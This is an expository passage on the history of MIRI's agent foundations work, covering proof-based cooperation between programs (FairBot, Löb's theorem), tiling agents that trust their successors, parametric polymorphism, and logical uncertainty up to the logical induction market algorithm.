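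The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough, and f(k) = k does under mild assumptions about how efficiently the system can describe its own proofs. If p(k) is the statement that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, FairBot's rule satisfies the theorem's premise, so the two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. Both defect when k is too small for any useful proof.

The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem and keeps count of the characters:

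1. Choose a limit g(k) that is much smaller than f(k), but still grows faster than the number of digits of k.
2. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a statement ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
3. Suppose that ψ(k) has such a proof. For large k, the system can extend it to a proof of p(k) with fewer than f(k) characters, so by assumption p(k) is true.
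4. This argument establishes ψ(k) for all large k at once, in one proof of some fixed length.
5. To prove ψ(k) for a particular k, we only have to add a few lines that mention k. In binary, one million takes just 20 digits. For large k, the whole proof therefore fits within g(k) characters.
6. So ψ(k) has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

Critch extends this to any two "fair" agents, meaning agents that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates. The agents can have different limits on proof length, as long as both limits are large, and each agent allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

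The theorem does not give a practical value for k. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists the size of k as an open problem for mathematicians and suggests first calculating the threshold for some simple programs. Levine also refers to a "repaired cooperation argument", so the step from the theorem to the agents seems to have needed correction. Even with a modest k, checking every possible proof could take far too long, because each extra character multiplies the number of proofs to check.

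In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues later checked bounded results of this kind in Lean, a computer system for verifying proofs. A. M. Berns had already written a Lean library covering modal agents, but it set no limit on proof length.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled a match that Critch and two co-authors had left open in 2022, between the bounded FairBot, called DupocBot, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In their proof system, swapping C (cooperate) and D (defect) throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. This exchange turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. Because DupocBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

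### No single best program

PrudentBot does well against three simple opponents, but no program can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes that program and rewards all others. Bárász and colleagues hoped to find a best program among modal agents, where such arbitrary punishment is harder. WaitFairBot was one obstacle, and they describe two more.

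TrollBot cooperates only with programs that PA proves to cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, a choice most people would consider sensible. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, a third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

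JustBot cooperates with any program that PA proves to cooperate with FairBot. A program that cooperated only with FairBot could exploit JustBot by defecting against it. No modal agent can do so, because JustBot and FairBot always make the same moves and modal agents cannot tell them apart.

The authors replied that nobody should expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot outside a thought experiment, and that PrudentBot might be "good enough" against opponents that arise naturally, but they had no formal version of this reply. They also left open what would happen in other games. Programs like FairBot can turn many games into a bargaining problem with several acceptable outcomes but provide no way to choose among them.

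Another objection comes from causal decision theory, which judges an action by the effects it causes. Suppose two FairBots are running in separate rooms, and one has just proved that the other will cooperate. If it now printed D, it would get 3 without affecting the other program's output. Critch answers that no program can achieve this outcome. A program that would print D at this point is not FairBot, and its opponent, having read its code, would have found no proof of cooperation. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about facing someone who has already predicted your choice. This puzzle helped motivate the original work.

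### When code is hard to read

Players rarely exchange their full source code in practice, and the code may be too complicated to prove anything about. Bárász and colleagues called the perfectly reliable exchange of code notably artificial and claimed only that such cooperation was possible in principle. In a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played randomly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, objects that researchers have achieved proof-based cooperation only among agents written in a purpose-built logic, and that nobody can hope to verify an arbitrary program written by an opponent. This objection is too strong as a claim about theory, because Critch's theorem applies to ordinary programs as well as purely logical agents, but it is more convincing about practice, because Critch's agents still depend on very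 long searches.

Programs can also cooperate without proofs, by simulating each other. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but any run may end the chain by cooperating outright. The chain almost certainly ends, after 20 runs on average if ε is 0.05, and the cooperation is copied back along it to both players. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Unlike FairBot, it is slightly exploitable, because with ε at 0.05 it cooperates with DefectBot 5 per cent of the time.

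Simulation becomes harder with three players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, the average is 1.9, and ten generations later there would be about 600 simulations for each original one. Levine reports that supporters of simulation nevertheless consider it more robust than the approach based on Löb's theorem.

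Duclaux and colleagues also study programs with only partial information about each other. Each program receives probabilities for what its opponent might be, and cooperates if the opponent is likely enough to be a program it would cooperate with. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation appeared suddenly as the information improved. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at a transparency of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not at 0.47. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The sharp threshold depends on the answer to an open question about proof lengths, although full cooperation was possible at high transparency either way.

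They also prove that partial information does not help if each player can switch to a program that plays differently but looks the same to the opponent. The outcomes are then exactly those of the ordinary game. So for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent need not see all the code but must be able to see at least some of the changes that affect how the program plays.

Some recent researchers use language models to read the programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats the models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well such models understand strategic code. They had each model predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right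 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled all the names in the code.

They then had a language model write programs for repeated games, showing it the opponent's program from the previous round. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model came to rely instead on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. In a simulated evolutionary contest, populations of cooperative agents were stable, but so were populations of agents told to deceive. These results show that models can often understand an opponent's program, but the researchers did not use formal proofs, so they did not test FairBot's kind of cooperation.

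Glass had players write their strategies in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player either shares a sum of money or takes it all, and a language model reads both players' strategies to work out which choice that player's strategy implies. The winner among nine strategies was Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it. This is close to FairBot's rule and has the same problem when two copies meet, because it is consistent for both to share or for both to take. The model's answer was that they share, but this was a judgement without a proof. The runner-up refused to share with players who are generous to everyone, much as PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The language model can recognise similar strategies written in different words, but Glass found that it sometimes misread cooperative opponents, so this method lacks the guarantee that a correct proof gives.

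## Agents that trust their successors

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it also stops an agent that acts only on proofs from approving a successor with the same proof system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for ways around this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the design can repeat across generations like tiles on a floor.

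### Three generations

The simplest way to get trust is to let each agent use a stronger proof system than its successor. Let PA′ be Peano arithmetic (PA) with an extra axiom for every sentence S: "if PA proves S, then S is true". Let PA″ be PA′ with the same kind of axiom about proofs in PA′. Now imagine three generations of the agent that runs a city's water supply:

| Agent | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
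|---|---|---|
| A | PA″ | PA′ |
| B | PA′ | PA |
| C | PA | no system as strong as PA |

A knows that B will act only if it has a proof in PA′ that the action is safe. Under A's axioms, whatever PA′ proves is true, so A can approve B. B approves C in the same way. C has no axiom of this kind, so it cannot approve another agent that relies on proofs in PA, even an exact copy of itself.

Each generation can also prove less than the one before. PA″ proves that PA′ is consistent, and PA′ proves that PA is consistent, but PA proves neither. Suppose an engineer offers the agents a valve controller that releases poison only if it finds a contradiction in PA. A and B can prove that the valve will never open, but C cannot.

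A designer could start with a thousand levels instead of three, but the thousandth rewrite would still fail. Even a small bug fix would use up a level, because the repaired program is a new agent whose proofs the old one has to trust.

### A chain with no last member

Herreshoff found an infinite chain of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system trusts the next. MIRI's review of 2013 calls the method the "infinite waterfall" and traces it to MIRI's unpublished work of 2003 to 2009. The extra axioms of Tₙ have a condition attached:

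If ψ(n), and Tₙ₊₁ proves S, then S is true.

One suitable choice for ψ(n) is "the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory". If set theory is consistent, PA can check this for any particular n, so Tₙ can drop the condition and trust Tₙ₊₁ completely. The condition matters when we want to show that Tₙ is consistent:

1. Suppose that set theory is inconsistent. It then has proofs of contradictions with arbitrarily large codes, so ψ(m) is false for some m at or beyond n.
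2. The extra axioms of Tₘ are then true automatically, because their condition fails. Tₘ therefore proves only truths.
3. If m is greater than n, the system just before Tₘ is right to trust it, and so also proves only truths. The same reasoning leads back, one system at a time, to Tₙ.
4. Set theory can carry out this argument. It therefore proves "if set theory is inconsistent, then Tₙ is consistent".
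5. If Tₙ really were inconsistent, set theory could verify the contradiction, and line 4 would give it a proof of its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory would then be inconsistent.

So if set theory is consistent, every Tₙ is consistent too. An agent using T₀ can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₂, and so on indefinitely.

### The procrastination paradox

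Consistency is not enough, however, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. Imagine that the agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on want someone to press a button. They do not care when. Each agent looks for a proof that a later agent will press it, and presses it only if there is no such proof. Aₙ can reason in Tₙ as follows:

1. Either my successor presses the button, or it has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
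2. Whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.
3. In either case, the button gets pressed after my turn.

Aₙ has now found its proof, so it does not press the button. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses it, and every system in the chain has proved something false. The argument relies only on each system fully trusting the next, so it applies to every chain of this kind, not just Herreshoff's.

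A weaker form of trust avoids the paradox. In the repaired chain, Tₙ proves only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Since all the systems are in fact consistent, the new axioms are true, and so is everything that follows from them.

Consistency still allows Tₙ to trust Tₙ₊₁ about a useful class of statements, those of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for any given number. If Tₙ₊₁ proved such a statement and some number k were an exception, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that k was an exception, and so would contradict itself. Tₙ can carry out this argument, so it can prove that any statement of this kind that Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.

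In a world that a program can simulate, "the reservoir is never poisoned" has this form, because we can check the reservoir at each step. The repair therefore works for goals about avoiding a disaster. It does not directly cover goals about getting something done, such as "someone eventually presses the button", because no single step can refute such a statement.

Each system in the repaired chain is still weaker than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this itself. But Fallenstein showed that all of them can have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. One reader objected that any such sequence that a program can compute collapses into a single theory, so the chain could never be useful. Fallenstein replied that T₀ is that single theory, since it contains every theorem of the later systems. Fallenstein added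 that rejecting T₁ for being weaker would also mean rejecting every sound system, including PA, because a stronger one always exists. An agent using T₀ also has a reason to choose a successor that uses T₁, since it cannot approve one that uses T₀.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's approach keeps the same proof system in every generation. It began online with *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, in which Fallenstein tried a known trick on a toy game and was somewhat surprised that it seemed to work. A reader found an error in the proof, and Fallenstein posted a simpler version the next day.

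The method, called parametric polymorphism, adds a constant κ to the language of PA. It stands for some natural number, but the axioms do not specify which. The new system, PAκ, trusts its own proofs at a cost of one unit of κ. For every statement φ about a number, it has the axiom:

If κ > 0 and PAκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

We can show that PAκ is sound by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms are automatically true. If the axioms are true when κ is 5, every theorem φ(κ) is true when κ is 5, which makes the axioms true when κ is 6. The same step takes us from any number to the next.

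Suppose the water-supply agent acts only if it has a proof in PAκ that the water will stay safe for the next κ steps. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule. The handover takes one step, and the agent can prove that the water is safe during it. It then reasons:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only on a proof that the water stays safe for κ steps after the handover.
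3. By the new axiom, the water does stay safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover.
4. Adding the handover itself gives κ steps.

The agent therefore approves the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way. Neither needs a weaker system. The agent's proof is correct for every value of κ, so someone outside the system can draw the stronger conclusion that the water stays safe for any number of steps.

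A reader of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong post from May 2014, expected some agent far down the chain to discover that κ was too small and fail to build an equal successor. The reply was that such an agent never discovers anything about κ. It can always tile, and the system can prove this.

The agent cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would trust PAκ about every sentence that doesn't mention κ, and the system would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. This seriously limits the agent when its goals are open-ended. If a successor has a proof that someone will eventually press the button, the parent can accept the conclusion only if it can prove that κ is greater than 0, which it can't. The parent therefore avoids the procrastination paradox, but it also cannot leave the job to a successor that would really do it. Nor can it use the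 successor's proofs to show that the water will be safe for ever, even though we can see from outside that it will be.

### Grafts and further problems

At the December 2013 workshop, participants combined parametric polymorphism with Herreshoff's chain to cover goals that do not obviously fit the "every number has property P" form. They called the combination "Fallenstein's monster" because the parts looked grafted together. Fallenstein hoped to find something neater.

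They also studied a problem called 5-and-10. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the statement S, "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get nothing". If S has a proof, the agent takes the $5, so the first half of S is true, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10. So PA proves "if S is provable, then S", and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The exact system in the tiling paper narrowly avoids this problem, but a simple and natural variant does not.

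Another doubt was whether equations that define a chain of theories by referring to later ones could have more than one solution. Will Sawin, a mathematician then at Princeton, guessed correctly that they could not, as long as a program can list the equations. If PA proves that two such lists of theories solve them, it also proves that the lists are equivalent. This is another way of stating Löb's theorem.

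The tiling results also covered only some kinds of agent. A satisficer accepts any action that it can prove will meet its goal, a meliorizer accepts any action that it can prove is at least as good as a fallback plan, and a maximizer looks for the best action. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) explained that his earlier proof with Fallenstein worked in environments about which the agent could prove some basic facts, and he showed that causal graphs (diagrams of causes and their effects) with a certain structure are one such environment. Translating the proof to causal graphs also gave simpler conditions for building a meliorizer that tiles. It did not produce a maximizer, and the discussion of the May 2014 post treats meliorizers as only the second kind of agent, after satisficers, that anyone had shown could tile.

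### Weaver's assertible sentences

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed a different kind of self-trust in "Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness" (2013). He extended PA with a predicate for assertible sentences, those one is entitled to assert. The extended system can show that whatever it proves is assertible, and in this sense it verifies its own soundness. Weaver applied this approach to agents that, like those in the tiling paper, may act only under precisely defined conditions.

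The system cannot also have a general law that every assertible sentence is true. If it did, assertibility would behave just like truth, and the liar paradox would return. The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows how the system avoids the paradox. The system proves the sentence false but cannot prove that nobody can assert it. It proves only that anyone who could assert it could also assert a contradiction. An agent is therefore assured only that its successor's conclusions are assertible, which is weaker than the assurance the designers of the water-supply agent wanted.

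Weaver visited a workshop for one day in 2013, but the visit may not have led to his paper. He put the paper online shortly before the December workshop opened on the 14th, so that workshop cannot have prompted it. If he visited an earlier one, it might have, but the tiling paper had been public since June and could have interested him without any visit.

### Reflection in proof assistants

These arguments were on paper, where it is easy to miss a gap between a sentence and its code. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a form of reflection into a working proof assistant in "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL". HOL, or higher-order logic, can make statements about all properties as well as all objects, and HOL4 is a program that checks proofs in it. Their tool gives results of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ". It works as follows:

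1. It assumes that a large cardinal exists, an infinity so large that HOL cannot prove there is one.
2. With this assumption, it constructs a model of HOL inside HOL.
3. HOL is sound, so any sentence that it proves is true in the model.
4. For the particular sentence φ, the tool produces a proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. So if φ is provable, φ holds.

HOL4 checks the proofs that the tool produces, so users do not have to trust the tool. The result does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the large cardinal makes the outer system stronger than the one it trusts, just as A's system was stronger than B's. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method with an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to get "model polymorphism", which is related to parametric polymorphism and is meant for verifying systems that can replace themselves. They built a tool that such a system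 might use, but they did not build the system.

MIRI lists Kumar, Fallenstein, Jason Gross of MIT, Jack Gallagher, and Daniel Selsam of Stanford among the participants in its April 2016 workshop on type theory and theorem provers. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein wrote "Löb's Theorem: A functional pearl of dependently typed quining" (2016), which formalises several versions of the theorem in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant.

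In a language like Agda, a statement corresponds to a type of data, and a proof of the statement is a program that produces data of that type. "S is provable" corresponds to the source code of such a program. An interpreter takes source code and runs it, so an interpreter for the whole language would prove "if S is provable, then S" for every S. Löb's theorem would turn this into a proof of every S, including contradictions. So a language cannot contain its own interpreter if all its programs finish and Löb's theorem holds in it. Gross and his co-authors wrote interpreters for their small languages in Agda, a stronger language, which showed that these languages are consistent if Agda is.

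This gave programmers a precise, machine-checked version of the obstacle but did not solve it. Soares and Fallenstein had already called the results from logical models partial solutions and still listed the obstacle as an open problem. They expected further progress from agents that reason under logical uncertainty. Demski, with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, later abandoned proof-based agents and studied tiling for several versions of updateless decision theory.

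### What each meeting added

Much of this work, including the infinite waterfall and the idea of parametric polymorphism, predated the workshops. Participants in the November 2012 workshop, including Christiano and Bárász, substantially refined the tiling research. Those at the April 2013 workshop improved both parametric polymorphism and Yudkowsky's draft. The July participants made only smaller advances on the obstacle, and participants at later workshops developed these advances.

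The December 2013 workshop is the most likely to have produced new mathematics on this problem. Six of its seven reports concern the obstacle or the tiling formalism. They include the general proof that a chain with full trust must be unsound, the sound replacement for such a chain, and a failed conjecture that one version of parametric polymorphism would let an agent rewrite itself without losing mathematical strength. Some of these ideas were older than the workshop, because the November meeting at Oxford had worked on the same topics. Fallenstein recalled that the "monster" came before the sound chain that later became part of it.

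The case for May 2014 is weaker. Tiling agents was one of the workshop's two announced subjects, and Soares attended. His report on causal graphs is on the same subject and dates from the same month, but nothing else links it to the workshop. The proof-assistant work came later and needed skills that the first workshops had not used. The meetings may have helped bring its authors together. Kumar had met Fallenstein at the Oxford workshop in 2013, if not before, and Gross and Fallenstein both attended a workshop in June 2015. The HOL paper appeared before the April 2016 workshop, so that workshop cannot have produced it. The Agda paper came out that year, and all three of its authors attended the workshop, but they could have begun the paper earlier.

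## From the workshops on logical uncertainty to logical induction

An agent that acts only on proofs has no opinion about a statement until it proves or disproves it. Mathematicians can make reasonable guesses before then. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has yet tried to divide by anything. A reasonable guess is that N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰. This uncertainty is logical because nothing about N is random, and more thought can reduce it without any new observation.

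In his slides for a talk on the subject, Critch compares two probabilities. The probability that a ten-sided die rolled out of sight shows a 7 is 10 per cent, however long we think about it. The probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might be 10 per cent after a minute's thought and 1 per cent after a day's, and with unlimited time it falls to zero.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of change, because coherent probabilities give every theorem probability 1, however long its proof. A perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. MIRI's workshops began working on it in July 2013, starting from a proposal by Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern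 California.

### Demski's prior over theories

In 2012, Demski proposed a random process for building a mathematical theory. The process draws one sentence after another, with short sentences more likely to come up early. It adds each sentence that is consistent with those already accepted and discards the rest. The probability of a statement is the chance that the finished theory contains it. To reason about arithmetic, we can start the theory with the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA).

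No program can carry this out exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can search for contradictions for a limited time and treat a set as consistent if it finds none. As it repeats this with more time, its estimates approach the true values. With little time, it can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 but cannot refute most false claims about the trillionth prime, so those claims keep middling probabilities. The probability distribution from the November 2012 workshop had no such intermediate estimates.

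Demski's probabilities are coherent in the limit. As far as Garrabrant and colleagues know, he was also the first to state formally a further requirement, that a reasoner should give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. This is difficult because a theory can have infinitely many axioms. If each had an independent probability of one half, the probability of all of them together would be zero.

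### July 2013: a true statement with probability zero

Many people would want more from such a distribution. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Logicians call this a Π₁ statement, meaning that it has the form "for all n" followed by something a program can check for any given n. A reasoner that has seen the conjecture hold for more and more numbers might be expected to approach certainty that it is true. Haim Gaifman proposed a requirement of this kind in 1964.

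The twin prime conjecture is more complex. It states that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. No single number can refute it, because there might always be a larger pair. Statements of the form "for all n there is an m" are called Π₂ statements.

The main result of the July 2013 workshop concerned programs whose probabilities converge to a coherent distribution. If that distribution gives probability 1 to every true Π₁ statement, then it gives probability 0 to some true Π₂ statement.

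To see why, let Pₙ(S) be the probability the program gives to S on day n, and let P(S) be the limit of Pₙ(S) as n grows. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "P(D) = 0". In full, D states that for every k there is a day after day k on which the program gives D a probability below 1/k, so D has the Π₂ form.

1. Suppose that D is false. Then some k is an exception, and on every day after day k the program gives D a probability of at least 1/k. So P(D) is at least 1/k.
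2. But "on every day after day k, the probability of D is at least 1/k" is then a true Π₁ statement, so P gives it probability 1.
3. That statement contradicts D, so P(D) must be 0, contrary to line 1.
4. D is therefore true, and P(D) = 0.

Will Sawin proved the result at the workshop, and participants called it Sawin's theorem. MIRI lists both Sawin and Demski among the eight attendees, and they wrote up the result together later in 2013. Readers asked whether Gaifman and Marc Snir had already proved it in 1982, but Demski thought they probably had not. Gaifman and Snir considered distributions that assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, which no program can approximate, whereas Sawin's theorem is about distributions that a program can approximate.

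Marcus Hutter and co-authors had recently defined a distribution that satisfies Gaifman's requirement and has many other desirable properties. With their theorem, Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate it. A computable method could not both become certain of true general laws and avoid ruling out more complex truths.

### December 2013: nine numbers in ten

Participants in the December workshop found a different kind of problem. Suppose all we know about a property Q is that it holds for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. Let n be the last 100 digits of the integer part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. Nobody can calculate n, and there seems to be no reason to think it special, so the probability of Q(n) should be 0.9. Christiano pointed out that Demski's proposal seemed to give about 0.5.

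The cause is the preference for short sentences. We have just described n in a couple of lines, whereas most numbers in the range have no description much shorter than their 100 digits. The random process is therefore likely to reach Q(n) early, when almost every other case is still undecided. At that point Q(n) and its negation are both compatible with the 90 per cent condition, so the process accepts each about half the time. The condition affects only the cases with longer descriptions, which come up later and bring the total to 90 per cent.

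A reader objected that the workshop's report had applied the evidence incorrectly, and gave an example in which we learn that exactly one of three sentences, a, b and c, is true. If we first toss a coin to decide whether a is true, a gets probability 1/2. But the correct method is to toss a coin for each sentence, then discard every outcome that conflicts with what we learned. Three equally likely outcomes remain, so a should get probability 1/3.

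Jeremy Hahn, who had written the report, replied that the evidence is itself a sentence, which the process may draw at any point. Call it q, and suppose that the order is a, q, b, c and that a fair coin decides each sentence that could still be true or false. The chance that a and q are both true is 1/4, as is the chance that q is true and a is false. If we correctly discard the outcomes where q is false, a still has probability 1/2, while b and c have 1/4 each, so conditioning does not remove the advantage of being drawn first.

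How much this matters in the full proposal is less certain. Demski argued that simple theories would dominate. If Q is "not divisible by 10", for instance, the process will soon favour that rule, which settles every case. Christiano was worried about a property with no simple rule behind it, whose cases look like the tosses of a biased coin. Demski's side replied that a theory can describe a pattern loosely. If Q(x) holds whenever either of two unpredictable properties holds, each Q(x) has probability 3/4, and more elaborate combinations come closer to 0.9. But they admitted that cases with short descriptions might still end up nearer to one half.

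Hahn distinguished two tasks: generalising from many observed cases to a claim such as "90 per cent of cases are like this", and applying that percentage to a particular case. Existing proposals, including Demski's, could already do the first but were poor at the second, especially when the case also belonged to another group with a different percentage. The participants considered alternatives, including one that gave random truth values to a finite set of sentences and discarded the inconsistent outcomes. Its answers depended heavily on which sentences were in the set, and did not converge as the set grew.

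### From single statements to sequences

MIRI held two introductory workshops on logical uncertainty in 2015, at the end of May and in early August. A project begun at the second was titled "What's logical coherence for anyway?", so the basic aims of the subject were still open. Scott Garrabrant is on neither list of participants. He attended only one workshop that year, coming from UCLA for the one on decision theory in early May.

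Garrabrant was then working with other people in Los Angeles, where there was a MIRIx group. Evan Lloyd, also at UCLA, came to the same May workshop, and Demski and Siddharth Bhaskar of UCLA came to one in June. All four helped write a paper on the Benford test, named after Benford's law, which says that in many collections of numbers, about 30.1 per cent begin with the digit 1 (the exact figure is the logarithm of 2 to base 10). The test uses a sequence of numbers that grows so fast that nobody can work out the first digits of its later members. A good reasoner's probability that the nth number begins with a 1 should approach 30.1 per cent as n increases, provided that no quick method does better. The paper gave an algorithm that passes the test.

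This changed the question from what probability a single unproved statement should have, which may have no right answer, to whether a method does well in the long run on an endless list of similar statements. We judge weather forecasters the same way, on many forecasts.

Passing the test did not make probabilities consistent with one another, and Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others addressed consistency separately in another 2016 paper. They called a reasoner inductively coherent if it met three conditions on lists that a fast program can produce. The probability of a contradiction must approach 0. If each statement in a list provably implies the next, the probability given to the nth statement on day n must converge. If exactly one statement in each of a list of triples is true, the sum of the three probabilities must approach 1. In MIRI's (2016) online question-and-answer session, Jessica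 Taylor described the whole effort as turning a vague problem into precise requirements, proving that some were possible and others not, and eventually finding a way to meet many of them at once.

### A market in sentences

MIRI announced logical induction on 12 September 2016. It starts from an old argument for the laws of probability. If your probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer you bets that each look fair to you but together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that you do not can always do this, so only someone who knew every theorem would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker with limited computing power be able to win without limit.

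"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as a market. A share in the sentence S pays $1 if S is true and nothing if S is false, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for S on that day. A slow process, such as a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic by length of proof, outputs more theorems each day.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. It counts as efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰. A strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices, and this number must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a strategy may not buy a full share at every price below 50 cents and sell one at every price from 50 cents up, because the number has to pass through zero between buying and selling.

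We value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if the losses under these valuations never exceed some fixed amount but the gains grow without limit. For example, if the market always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader who buys one a day makes 50 cents a day once the theorem has been published.

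Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is published, at least one of the two pays out in every remaining assignment, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

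### How the algorithm sets prices

"Logical Induction" then had to show that a program can produce such prices. This is difficult because the prices must withstand traders who respond to those same prices, the circularity that the November 2012 participants also faced. If the traders' orders could jump as prices change, there might be no solution. Suppose a trader buys a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents, and sells it otherwise. The trader profits at every price, because the sentence is true whenever the trader buys and false whenever it sells. If the trader's orders must instead change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does nothing.

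The algorithm has three parts.

1. **Prices against one trader.** Start with any prices for the sentences that the trader might trade today. Raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, lower it by the number the trader would sell, and keep it between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of prices stays where it is. At those prices the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and so cannot gain whatever turns out to be true. The program searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough that the trader can gain at most $2⁻ⁿ on day n. Over all days together, the trader gains less than $1.
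2. **Budgets.** A program wraps each trader in a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could take the trader's losses past b, and stops the trader altogether if its unscaled trades would have lost that much. A trader who would never have lost b dollars is unaffected.
3. **The combined trader.** A program can list all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. If a program overruns its limit, it makes no trade that day. The combined trader copies the orders of trader number k, with budget b, multiplied by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. It does this for every k and b, and brings in trader k on day k, so that each day's calculation is finite.

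The prices each day are those that part 1 finds against the combined trader. Suppose that some efficient trader could exploit the market. With a large enough budget, its winnings would still have no limit, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of them. Trader k with budget b can cost the combined trader at most b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars, and these amounts add up to $2, so its losses on all the other traders are limited. The combined trader's total gain would therefore have no limit either. But part 1 keeps that gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

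### Correcting the price of a digit

A small example shows the parts at work. Take a list of digits of π that are so far out that no fast method predicts them, and suppose that one in ten is a 7. Each day the market prices the statement that the next digit on the list is a 7. To keep things simple, suppose that the slow process settles each digit a day later, and that there are only two traders. If the price is p dollars, their orders are:

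- Trader A buys 10 × (0.10 − p) shares.
- Trader B buys 30 × (0.30 − p) shares.

A negative number means a sale. A trades as though 10 cents were the right price, and B, who trades more heavily, as though it were 30 cents. The combined order is 10 − 40p, which is zero when p is 0.25, so the market opens at 25 cents, well above the 10 cents that the digits justify. At that price B buys 1.5 shares and A sells 1.5.

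B pays 37.5 cents a day and gets back 15 cents on average, because one share in ten pays out. So B loses 22.5 cents a day and A gains as much. If B has a budget of $9, the money is nearly gone after about 40 days, and the algorithm scales B's orders down towards nothing. A stops trading only when the price is 10 cents, and the market moves there. In the full algorithm, the price would move more gradually, because copies of B with larger budgets would last longer, although each has half the weight of the one before.

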